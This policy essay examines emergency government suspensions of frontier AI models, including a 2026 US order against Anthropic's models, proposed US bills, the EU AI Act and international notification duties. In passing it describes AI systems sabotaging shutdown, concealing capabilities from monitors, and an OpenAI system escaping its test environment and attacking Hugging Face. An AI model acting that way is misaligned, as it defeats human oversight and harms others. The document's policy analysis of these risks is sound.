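Roll Call describes the Amazon method as more serious, saying it let the model identify vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. The accounts differ on the most important point, since a tool that only repairs code is much less dangerous than one that shows how to attack it. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, because the government's reasons reached the public mostly through Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares and had a strong incentive to play down the problem. Officials may also have had evidence they did not share.

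The order's form is also hard to reconcile with the danger. A jailbreak works for Americans as well as foreigners, so many possible attackers would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to apply the nationality-based ban as written. The department may have chosen that form simply because export law was the tool it had.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, describes an earlier dispute between the company and the administration. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, seeking exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models in February, and in March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic was challenging in court. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the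 administration, said he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to Anthropic, arguing that it had advertised Mythos as too dangerous for general release and so had little reason to complain when a government believed it.

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order did not meet that standard.

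### Whether other governments knew

The European Commission responded within two days, telling Washington that the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). It objected to the terms of the order, which would have cut off Europeans but not Americans. Euronews covered other European reactions in *'Wake-up call'* (2026). In Australia, Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted an expert who expected the decision to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region.

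No published account establishes that Washington warned any of these governments. Anthropic does not mention a warning in its statement, and neither do Kahn or Roll Call. This is only weak evidence that no warning was given, because allies often share security information privately, and a government told in confidence would have had little reason to disclose it. The United Kingdom is the ally most likely to have known something, because its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But that work in the spring does not show that British officials knew about the order in June.

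Even with a copy of the letter, other governments would have learned only that foreigners had lost access, because it did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's public statement included more detail about the supposed jailbreak than the directive did.

### Restoration, and a licence in all but name

The Commerce Department lifted the controls later in June and Anthropic redeployed the models, according to Roll Call. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the restoration to 1 July, which would mean users were without the models for about nineteen days. Roll Call does not report what changed, so it is unclear whether Anthropic fixed something or the department changed its mind.

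Lawfare treats the episode as part of a wider practice. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any intention to require licences. The government then forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argues that developers now need official consent in practice, despite the order's disclaimer.

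The description is fair about the effect on companies. A true licensing system, however, would normally have published criteria and a right of appeal, and Anthropic received neither with its letter. The GPT-5.6 case is even harder to cover with a duty to notify, because when a government asks a company to hold back and the company agrees, there may be no order to report.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could stop a company from developing the model, releasing it or using it internally. The power would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

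The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

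The Secretary would normally act in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The company must first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must produce the evidence and justify the order. A final order requires written findings and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

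The bill's safeguards are weaker in the first few weeks. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, redacted where necessary, but not provisional ones. Under these rules, the government could have ordered a nineteen-day shutdown like the one in June without ordinary judicial review or publishing anything.

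The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to send four congressional committees a copy of every order and its basis within three days, and to notify them within seven days of an order ending. The submission, which could include a classified annex, would contain close to what a good derogation notice does. The Act would not require officials to send it to foreign governments, but they could adapt it for that purpose with little extra work.

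It would also have changed the legal basis for the June order. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so an export directive issued for that reason would be unenforceable. An administration could try to avoid the rule by citing a lesser or different security concern, and a court would then have to determine its real reason.

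Anthropic's main defence in June might not have succeeded under the bill either. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", which would seem to favour a company whose competitors offer the same help. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only when the information can be found outside a foundation model, the bill's term for general-purpose AI. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about a capability that several chatbots share.

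The sponsors have since revised their proposal. The updated version adds broader incident reporting and civil penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary of 23 November. The commentary does not mention any change to the emergency orders.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

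The trigger is an event that has already happened. The Secretary must determine that one of four kinds of incident has occurred outside structured testing:

- something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
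- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

This would probably not have covered the June case, in which the government had reported no incident but feared what people might do with a jailbreak. The exclusion for testing could also rule out incidents like one that occurred days before the bill's introduction, when an OpenAI system that included an unreleased model broke out of its test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI described this as an incident during an internal evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the system escaped, but the text does not settle the point.

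The Secretary's order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which resembles the test for derogations. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date and no criteria for lifting an order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer in five days. The company would have 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

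The bill is stronger on verification. After the company confirmed that it had carried out the order, the Secretary would have to check this through an audit, technical data, an on-site inspection or another forensic method. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records and, where practicable, tell every operator and user about the order. A foreign ministry could therefore learn of the shutdown if it used the system. The Secretary would have to report to Congress, with no deadline, but would not have to inform foreign governments.

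### Proposals without a published text

The other American proposals are much less definite. On 19 November, three members of the House released an outline of a SAFE AI Act and said they were still seeking comments on the legislative text. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", but it does not identify the official who would give the order or specify how long it would last.

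*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week, but no text was public as of 14 September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on reporting by Reuters, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have. A block on release differs from an emergency shutdown because nobody abroad would yet depend on the model.

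California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations on 18 November that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Bureau of AI complains that neither the California recommendations nor the House outline describes the evidence that would prove an "emergency" or a "serious and immediate danger", respectively.

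A shutdown ordered by California could have global effects because several leading developers are based there, but the state does not conduct foreign policy. The federal government would have to send any international notice, so California would need to be under a duty to inform it first. The July text of the FRONTIER Act may leave the state's power to order shutdowns in place. It would block new state rules on safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but it does not list emergency shutdowns, and its exclusivity rule binds only federal officials.

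### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

Of these measures, only the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is already a law made for AI. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk to the Union if its evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. A provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these rules.

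The power is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because providers can be fined for not complying. But the procedure suits a regulator with time to investigate, and Article 93 has no accelerated track for a sudden danger. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can accept binding commitments in place of further action. A withdrawal would apply only to the EU market, although a provider might find it easier to withdraw the model everywhere, as Anthropic did in June.

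Article 93 of the EU AI Act does not require the Commission to tell governments outside the Union about a withdrawn model. A national authority that provisionally restricts an AI system under another part of the Act must inform the Commission and the other member states.

| Measure | Who may order it | Trigger | Duration | Review | Duty to tell foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, June 2026 | Commerce Department | National security; no details in the letter | No end date reported; about 19 days in practice | None reported | None reported |
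| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable terms of 90 days | Hearing, then federal courts | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | One of four kinds of incident | No limit | Reconsideration, then federal appeals court | None |
| SAFE AI Act, announcement | Not specified | Serious and immediate danger | Not specified | Due process, without details | Not specified |
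| Senate draft, September | Federal government | Model judged unsafe | Not reported | Federal court | Not reported |
| California's recommendations | State government | Emergency | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit | EU courts | None outside the EU |

### Pauses that companies chose

Developers have also paused work voluntarily. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.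 He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

These pauses went further in one respect than the June directive, which cut off users but did not stop Anthropic from training models. But they had less effect on other countries, because no customer lost a system already in use. The companies set the terms themselves and could change them without asking anyone.

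A duty modelled on Article 4 would not apply to either pause, because no government ordered them. It is less clear whether the duty would apply when officials are involved informally, as they were when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. A government that wanted to avoid giving notice could ask for a voluntary pause and leave the company to announce it.

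## When a government suspends an AI system, what obligation does it derogate from?

A government that suspends an AI system usually has no obligation to derogate from, because no treaty requires states to allow the development or use of AI. A suspension may affect free expression, the right to benefit from science, or trade in services, but the treaties on all three already leave governments wide discretion. The parallel with derogation is much closer when states have agreed to limit AI and one of them wants a temporary exemption.

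### Freedom to receive information

Article 19 of the ICCPR protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas through any medium, "regardless of frontiers". A chatbot's answers are plausibly information, so an order that cuts off its users could interfere with this right. An order that halts a training run is less likely to interfere with it, because nobody yet receives anything from an unfinished model.

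An order that interferes with the right may still be lawful. Article 19 lets a state restrict the right by law where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals. The UN Human Rights Committee cites Article 19 as an example of an article that allows limitations, and a state does not have to notify anyone when it imposes them.

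The test for limiting a right is demanding, at least on paper. Under the United Nations' Siracusa Principles, the state must show that the measure meets a pressing public or social need and is no more restrictive than its purpose requires. The law authorizing the measure must already be in force, apply generally and be clear to everyone, and people must be able to challenge its abuse. The state can invoke national security only to protect the nation's existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force. Concern that a model would help criminals break into company networks might not meet that definition. A government with that concern could more easily rely on public order, which the Principles define as the rules that keep society functioning.

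The June directive, which cited national security without details, would give a reviewer little to assess on any of these points. The United States has not accepted the Optional Protocol, so no individual could complain to the Committee about the directive. The Committee could ask about it when it next reviewed the country's periodic report, perhaps years later.

An order against one or two models is unlikely to require a government to derogate from Article 19, but a much broader measure might. Suppose a government shut down every general-purpose chatbot in the country for several weeks because it could not tell which ones an attacker had compromised. Its lawyers might doubt that they could justify the shutdown as an ordinary limitation, and a notice under Article 4 would then be appropriate.

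### The right to benefit from science

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, adopted alongside the ICCPR in 1966, comes closer to protecting AI development itself. Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires states to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. A researcher could at least cite this article if the government stopped their training run.

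A claim that suspending one product for a few weeks breaches this covenant would be hard to win, because states undertake to realise the rights in it progressively, as their resources allow. The covenant also lets states limit the rights by law to promote the general welfare. It has no derogation clause and no procedure for notifying emergency measures.

Membership is also a problem, because neither the ICESCR nor the ICCPR binds both China and the United States. China has ratified only the ICESCR, and the United States has ratified only the ICCPR.

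### Trade in services

Trade law is a more promising source of such an obligation, because governments have made specific commitments that an AI suspension could break. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) lists the sectors it opens to foreign suppliers, and many have listed computer services. If the European Commission withdrew an American company's model from the EU market, the United States could ask whether the withdrawal was consistent with the EU's commitments.

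The June directive is harder to bring under these rules. The US government restricted an American company's sales to foreigners. The commitments mainly protect foreign companies that want to sell into a country, and give much less protection to foreign customers who want to buy from it.

A government that had broken a commitment could still rely on an exception. One covers measures necessary to protect public order or human life and health. Another lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia under the equivalent rule for goods, a WTO panel held that it could decide for itself whether such an emergency existed. It rejected the argument, made by some governments, that the wording leaves the decision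 entirely to them. A newly discovered jailbreak would not clearly count as an emergency of this kind.

A member that uses the security exception for an emergency of this kind must also inform the WTO's services council as fully as possible. Of the existing duties an AI suspension might affect, this one is closest to derogation because it combines a promise, an exception and a duty to report.

### Users abroad and orders aimed at foreigners

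Under Article 2 of the ICCPR, a state owes its obligations to people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long held that a person must meet both conditions. The Human Rights Committee disagrees, and said in 2004 that a state must also respect the rights of anyone abroad who is within its power or effective control. The Committee's reading clearly covers a prisoner held by soldiers in another country, but less clearly covers someone in Brussels who has lost access to a chatbot run from California.

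Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights arguably protects a user abroad too, because the government controls whether that user can receive the information and the article applies "regardless of frontiers". The Human Rights Committee took a similar view of the right to life in 2018, when it said that a state's duties can extend to people abroad whose lives its activities foreseeably and directly affect. Extending this to chatbot access would be a large step, and the United States would almost certainly reject it.

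The June directive therefore affected two groups with different legal positions. Foreign nationals inside the United States had Covenant rights against the US government, but the much larger group of users abroad probably had none. A notice limited to suspended Covenant obligations would leave out the people foreign governments were most concerned about.

The directive also singled out foreigners. The Covenant's general equality provisions forbid discrimination on many grounds, including national origin and "other status", but Article 4's shorter list omits both. That list alone would therefore not invalidate an emergency order aimed at foreigners. The drafters probably left out national origin because states at war commonly restrict enemy nationals.

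A derogation could fail for other reasons. The UN Human Rights Committee considers that some elements of the right to non-discrimination cannot be suspended in any emergency, and every measure must be strictly required by the emergency. The June directive had the same weakness as Britain's detention of foreign terrorism suspects, because citizens could pose a similar threat.

The rule for ordinary limitations is stricter. According to the Siracusa Principles, a limitation may not discriminate contrary to Article 2, whose list of prohibited grounds includes national origin. Citizenship is slightly different from national origin, but the Committee treated it as an "other status" in 1989, in a case about French army pensions for Senegalese veterans. A government whose AI order cut off foreigners might therefore have a legal reason to prefer derogation, which has a shorter list of prohibited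 grounds, although it would first have to show a threat to the life of the nation.

### Reporting restrictions or reporting exemptions

Existing law rarely requires a derogation, so a duty to notify would need a new agreement. States could write that agreement in two ways.

Governments could promise only to inform each other when they suspend or restrict a frontier AI system. This duty would be fairly easy to accept because each government would remain free to act as it liked, but for the same reason it would offer little reward for compliance. A state that derogates under Article 4 gets temporary release from an obligation in return for its notice. Since a state would need no such release to restrict an AI system, its main reason to report would be the hope that others will do the same.

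Alternatively, states could first agree to limits on AI, such as a cap on the compute used in a training run, and let a party exceed them temporarily in an emergency if it notified the others. This exemption clause would have almost every element of Article 4: an obligation, an emergency that justifies suspending it, and a notice that explains the suspension. For example, a government whose country is under a severe cyberattack might want to train a defensive model larger than the cap allows. It would declare the exemption, give its reasons and say when it would return to the limit.

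The exemption clause is the better legal parallel, but it would apply when a government permitted more AI development than the treaty allowed, which is the opposite of what the June directive did. A government that shut down a model would be staying within the treaty and would have nothing to report under the clause. An agreement could require governments to report both restrictions and exemptions, but the risk of abuse would differ. A government might impose a restriction to hurt a foreign competitor or punish a company, or use an exemption to get ahead of its rivals.

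### Why an exemption has to cost something

Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of exemption mainly in trade agreements, where they call it an escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, define it as a provision that lets a country suspend its concessions without violating or ending the agreement. They ask when governments would want one and how much a country should have to give up to use it.

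In their model, two countries trade a single good, and each has one firm. A firm earns more when its own government raises trade barriers and less when the other government does. In every period, an unexpected shock changes how hard each firm can press for protection. Leaders know the current pressure at home, but not what pressure either government will face later. The two governments first negotiate a penalty for using the escape clause and then set their trade barriers repeatedly. Each is tempted to cheat, although both do better if they cooperate.

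A simple example shows why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose a government gains *s* from breaking the rules for one period, incurs a penalty of *k* for using the escape clause, and would lose *L* if the agreement ended for good. It will want to use the clause whenever *s* is greater than *k*, and it will prefer the clause to abandoning the agreement as long as *k* is less than *L*.

Let *L* be 10. With no escape clause, a government that would gain 7 from breaking the rules keeps to them, while one that would gain 12 abandons the agreement. If there is a clause and a government loses 4 by using it, both governments use it and then return to the rules. The clause keeps the second government in the agreement, but it also lets the first break rules it would otherwise have kept. If the penalty for using the clause fell to 1, governments would use it so often that the agreement would mean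 little. If the penalty rose to 15, neither government would use the clause, and the one that would gain 12 would abandon the agreement.

Rosendorff and Milner conclude that an escape clause with a moderate penalty makes cooperation deeper and more durable. It also makes agreement easier to reach, because governments know they won't be stuck with bad terms in every future situation. Other parties tolerate its use because they may need it themselves. Under the trade rules of the time, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the affected exporters or accept equivalent retaliation. Governments could get similar protection with a smaller penalty by accusing foreign firms of dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices, and Rosendorff and Milner expect them to do that more often. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it penalized emergency exemptions but let governments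 approve "safety research" above the cap with little scrutiny.

Requiring a government to give something up to use the exemption also helps when other parties can't tell whether an emergency is real, because the government has less reason to invent one. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies agreements in which each government has private information about the political pressure it faces. A government that cites an AI danger may likewise hold classified evidence.

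By this standard, a state gives up little by derogating under Article 4. It pays no compensation to the other parties, and they have no useful way to retaliate by suspending their own citizens' rights. The main consequence is scrutiny at home, which many governments have little reason to fear. An AI exemption clause that copied only the notice would have the same flaw. The clause could also require something more of the state, such as accepting inspectors during the exemption or giving up an equivalent amount of compute afterwards.

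The theory also fits AI less well because the effects of an exemption can outlast it. When a country removes an emergency tariff, trade returns to roughly what it was. But a model trained under an exemption still exists when the exemption ends, and its developers keep what they learned. To restore the earlier position, the agreement would have to require the government to delete the model or place it under outside control. If a single dangerous training run could cause a catastrophe, even that would come too late. Rosendorff and Milner observe that some arms control agreements, including the Strategic Arms Limitation agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, had no escape clause. The risk of irreversible harm may be a good reason to leave one out.

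### What draft AI agreements allow

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. For existing models, they would ban further training above 10^23. A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, whose first members, the United States and China, could each veto decisions.

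The draft has several ways to change or depart from the rules at short notice, as well as a slower way to leave.

| Provision | What it permits | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change | New compute thresholds, cluster sizes or research restrictions | Head of the technical body | 30 days, unless the Council approves it |
| Pause order | Stopping a monitored training run or a class of runs | Technical body | Until the body considers it safe to continue |
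| Carve-out | Training above the ban for uses such as medicine or safety tests | Technical body, subject to veto | None stated |
| Protective action | Sabotage, seizure or military action against a superintelligence project | The state that acts, with later review by the Council | Until the threat ends |
| Withdrawal | Leaving the agreement | The state that leaves | 12 months' notice |

None of these lets a party exempt itself temporarily. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which describes all fifteen articles, mentions no such clause either. A government that wanted to exceed the cap in an emergency would need a carve-out, which either the United States or China could block, whereas a state can derogate under Article 4 of the ICCPR without permission.

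Withdrawal would be too slow for most emergencies and very burdensome. The departing state would have to spend its year of notice removing or disabling its large clusters of AI chips under supervision, and other parties could still use force against it later. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one country's departure could lead others to follow. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, they have set the cost of leaving extremely high, and they rely on inspections and the threat of attack to make cheating even worse for a state than leaving. A frightened government might still cheat, and Scher and colleagues concede in the draft's commentary that no agreement can stop a state from taking protective action it considers necessary for its security.

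Two of the draft's smaller provisions are closer to a derogation notice. A party that discovers a training run on its territory that exceeds the limits must halt it and report it to the technical body, and the run may resume only with that body's approval. This is close to a duty to report an emergency restriction, but it covers only runs that were already illegal, so it would not apply to a government that stopped a lawful model because of a newly discovered danger.

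The other provision, on protective action, requires a state that attacks a superintelligence project to publish a statement at the start, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the purpose, identify the targets, set conditions for stopping and promise to stop once they are met. The Council then reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. In some ways this is stricter than Article 4, which does not require a state to set conditions for ending a derogation. Although the provision covers sabotage and air strikes, it is the best model for an AI notice, and much of its wording would suit a shutdown order.

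In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) focuses on how such an agreement should end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have accepted a compute cap, and recommends a five-year term during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could withdraw at any time because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

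Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a data centre for a training run at the limit, once it had acquired enough chips. The fastest such project so far took about four months, and the parties would need to be free of the cap before the data centre was finished. In a set of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, only 28 per cent had similar or shorter notice periods. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could build frontier AI.

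Four months is still a long time in an AI emergency, and withdrawal is permanent even though the emergency may be temporary. Finke also rates "extraordinary events" poorly as a condition for exit, both for how well it tracks the actual risk and for how well others can verify it. North Korea used similar wording to announce its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many states still do not accept that it left.

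States sometimes suspend treaties that don't provide for suspension. In 2023, Russia accused the United States of failing to comply with New START and announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has since expired and was the last to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. New START had a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause, so it didn't set out what Russia had to explain or when it had to resume. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. A suspension clause might not have changed Russia's decision, but it would have given the United States a standard for judging it.

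This is all hypothetical, because no international limit on frontier AI is in force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI-related incidents. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that their leaders agreed in November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but that neither side explained how this would work. The incident channel could carry reports of restrictions, but it sets no limit from which either country could need an exemption.

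MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the two countries should exchange technical practices and avoid an arms-control-style deal. They would also keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda. That may make talks easier to sustain, but it would exclude orders like the one the United States issued in June.

### What a notice could still do

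Without a suspended obligation, a notice could no longer excuse a breach. Its other functions would survive to different degrees.

A notice would still be useful to other governments. Under a simple reporting duty, they would have no compliance to monitor beyond the reporting itself, but they could learn why a system their agencies relied on had stopped, and whether to look for the same danger in other models.

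A notice would also create a dated record of the government's reasons. If the government had written an official account of the alleged jailbreak in June, others could have compared it with Anthropic's and checked whether the government's explanation changed later. This requires no prior limit on AI, though the government would have to reveal enough for a useful comparison.

The guard against pretext is much harder to preserve. Under the Siracusa Principles, a government must proclaim an emergency in good faith, based on an objective assessment of the facts, and a proclamation made in bad faith violates international law. A government that gave a false reason for an AI shutdown might violate only the duty to report honestly. To deter pretexts, a reporting agreement would need a substantive test, such as proportionality, and somebody to apply it. An exemption clause would start with an advantage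 here, because the other parties could measure the exemption against the agreed cap.

An end date would be the easiest feature to keep. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders and the 30-day emergency changes in MIRI's draft show that drafters can set one without a human rights treaty. The government would then have to justify any extension, and foreign users would know when to expect a decision. The system might still not return, since the developer could have withdrawn it permanently by then.

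## Which other international notification duties come closer?

The closest existing duty is in the International Health Regulations, binding rules on the cross-border spread of disease that the World Health Organization (WHO) administers. Under Article 43, a government that turns back travellers or goods for health reasons must explain its decision to the WHO within 48 hours, even if the measure is lawful and the government has not proclaimed an emergency. A duty like this would avoid two obstacles to using Article 4 of the ICCPR for AI. But governments have often restricted travel without giving reasons. The rule also does not cover security measures, and the US government justified its June directive on national security grounds.

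Some notification duties require a state to report a hazard, such as an outbreak or a reactor accident, regardless of how it has responded. Others require it to report a measure, meaning a restriction it has imposed. Article 4 and Article 43 both require states to report measures, but the Regulations also require them to report hazards.

### Reporting an outbreak

The World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, adopted the present Regulations in 2005, two years after the SARS outbreak. The previous version covered only a few diseases, including cholera, plague and yellow fever. The 2005 version applies to any event that might spread disease internationally, and it has 197 parties. The Assembly amended it in 2024, and the full text appears in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

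Under Article 6, a state must report any event on its territory that may amount to an international health emergency. Officials ask whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two of the four answers are yes, the state must report to the WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, such as smallpox, require a report in every case.

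The 24 hours start at the official assessment rather than the first sign of illness, so officials who assess slowly gain time. A separate annex limits this by giving them 48 hours to assess an urgent event. The state must then keep sending details, including laboratory results, the source of the risk, and the number of cases and deaths. It must also report the health measures it has taken, so a hazard report under Article 6 can include notice of a measure.

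The WHO may use reports from other sources, such as doctors or journalists, without waiting for the government, and ask the state to confirm or deny them within 24 hours. The Regulations call this "verification", although the state is only giving its own account. If the state refuses the WHO's help and the risk is serious enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other governments.

States that report to the WHO get some confidentiality in return. The WHO generally may not circulate a state's own report until it has declared an international emergency, confirmed that the disease is spreading across borders, or found that other governments need to act. A derogation notice goes to every party to the treaty from the start. A government unsure how serious an event is may find it easier to report to one technical body first.

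The record on speed is poor. In a report to the 2021 Health Assembly, the WHO described considerable delays during 2020, both in reporting events and in answering its requests for confirmation, and said earlier years had been similar. It posted 149 updates on 126 events in 2020 to a website for national contact points, but these figures do not show how many events governments failed to report.

### Reporting a border restriction

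Article 43 addresses a different problem. Governments frightened by an outbreak abroad tend to close their borders, and much of the harm falls on the country with the outbreak. The Regulations allow states to go beyond the WHO's advice if their measures are based on scientific principles and the available evidence, give at least as much protection as the WHO's recommendations, and do not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than reasonably available alternatives would.

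A state must notify the WHO within 48 hours of putting into effect a measure that significantly interferes with international traffic. Such interference generally means refusing entry or departure to people or goods, or delaying them for more than 24 hours. According to the WHO's *IHR Travel & Trade Measures*, the state must supply its health rationale and scientific information, and the WHO must share them with the other parties. The deadline does not apply to measures that the WHO has already recommended.

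After assessing the reasons, the WHO may ask the state to reconsider the measure but cannot order the state to lift it. The state must review the measure within three months, and any affected country may request consultations about the evidence and a possible solution. The 2024 amendments allow the WHO's Director-General to facilitate these talks and require the participants to keep them confidential unless they agree otherwise.

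Enforcement is weak beyond that. A new committee of all the parties is to support implementation in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" manner. Arbitration is compulsory only between states that have agreed to it in advance.

### What happened during Ebola and COVID-19

In August 2014, the WHO declared the West African Ebola outbreak an international emergency and advised against general travel bans. For *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, Rhymer and Speare (2016) searched official, travel and news websites for each of the 196 parties in March and April 2015, and wrote to embassies when they found too little. They obtained usable information for 187.

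Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread transmission. Another 15 imposed substantial restrictions, such as quarantine or a medical certificate. In total, 58 states, or 31 per cent, exceeded or disregarded the WHO's advice. The proportion that broke the law could be lower, because Article 43 lets states exceed the advice under certain conditions. Rhymer and Speare also didn't measure how many of the 58 reported their restrictions to the WHO, so their study can't show the rate of compliance with the 48-hour rule.

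One of their cases shows why a duty to give scientific reasons is useful. Afghanistan required visa applicants to have a doctor's certificate that they were free of Ebola. But the disease can take 21 days to appear, and a laboratory test may miss it until the third day of symptoms. A traveller could get a valid certificate and fall ill three weeks later. A health ministry would have struggled to explain this rule to foreign experts if required to do so.

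Some governments thought Article 43 did not apply to them. When the WHO asked for reasons during the Ebola outbreak, several replied that their measures were not "health-related", according to *The Stellenbosch Consensus on Legal National Responses to Public Health Risks* (Habibi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020). The Consensus is an interpretation of Article 43 by specialists in international law and global health, who consider those governments mistaken. Australia suspended visa processing for citizens of the affected countries and said that this was not a travel ban.

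The Regulations leave some room for such arguments because their definition of a health measure excludes "law enforcement or security measures". Habibi and colleagues also criticize the WHO for monitoring additional measures inconsistently since the Regulations took effect.

By 29 February 2020, two months into the COVID-19 outbreak, 38 states had reported measures that significantly interfered with international traffic, according to WHO (2020). Over the whole pandemic, 23 states derogated from the ICCPR. The two figures cover different measures, but the comparison suggests that health officials will send a technical notice more readily than diplomats will announce a suspension of rights.

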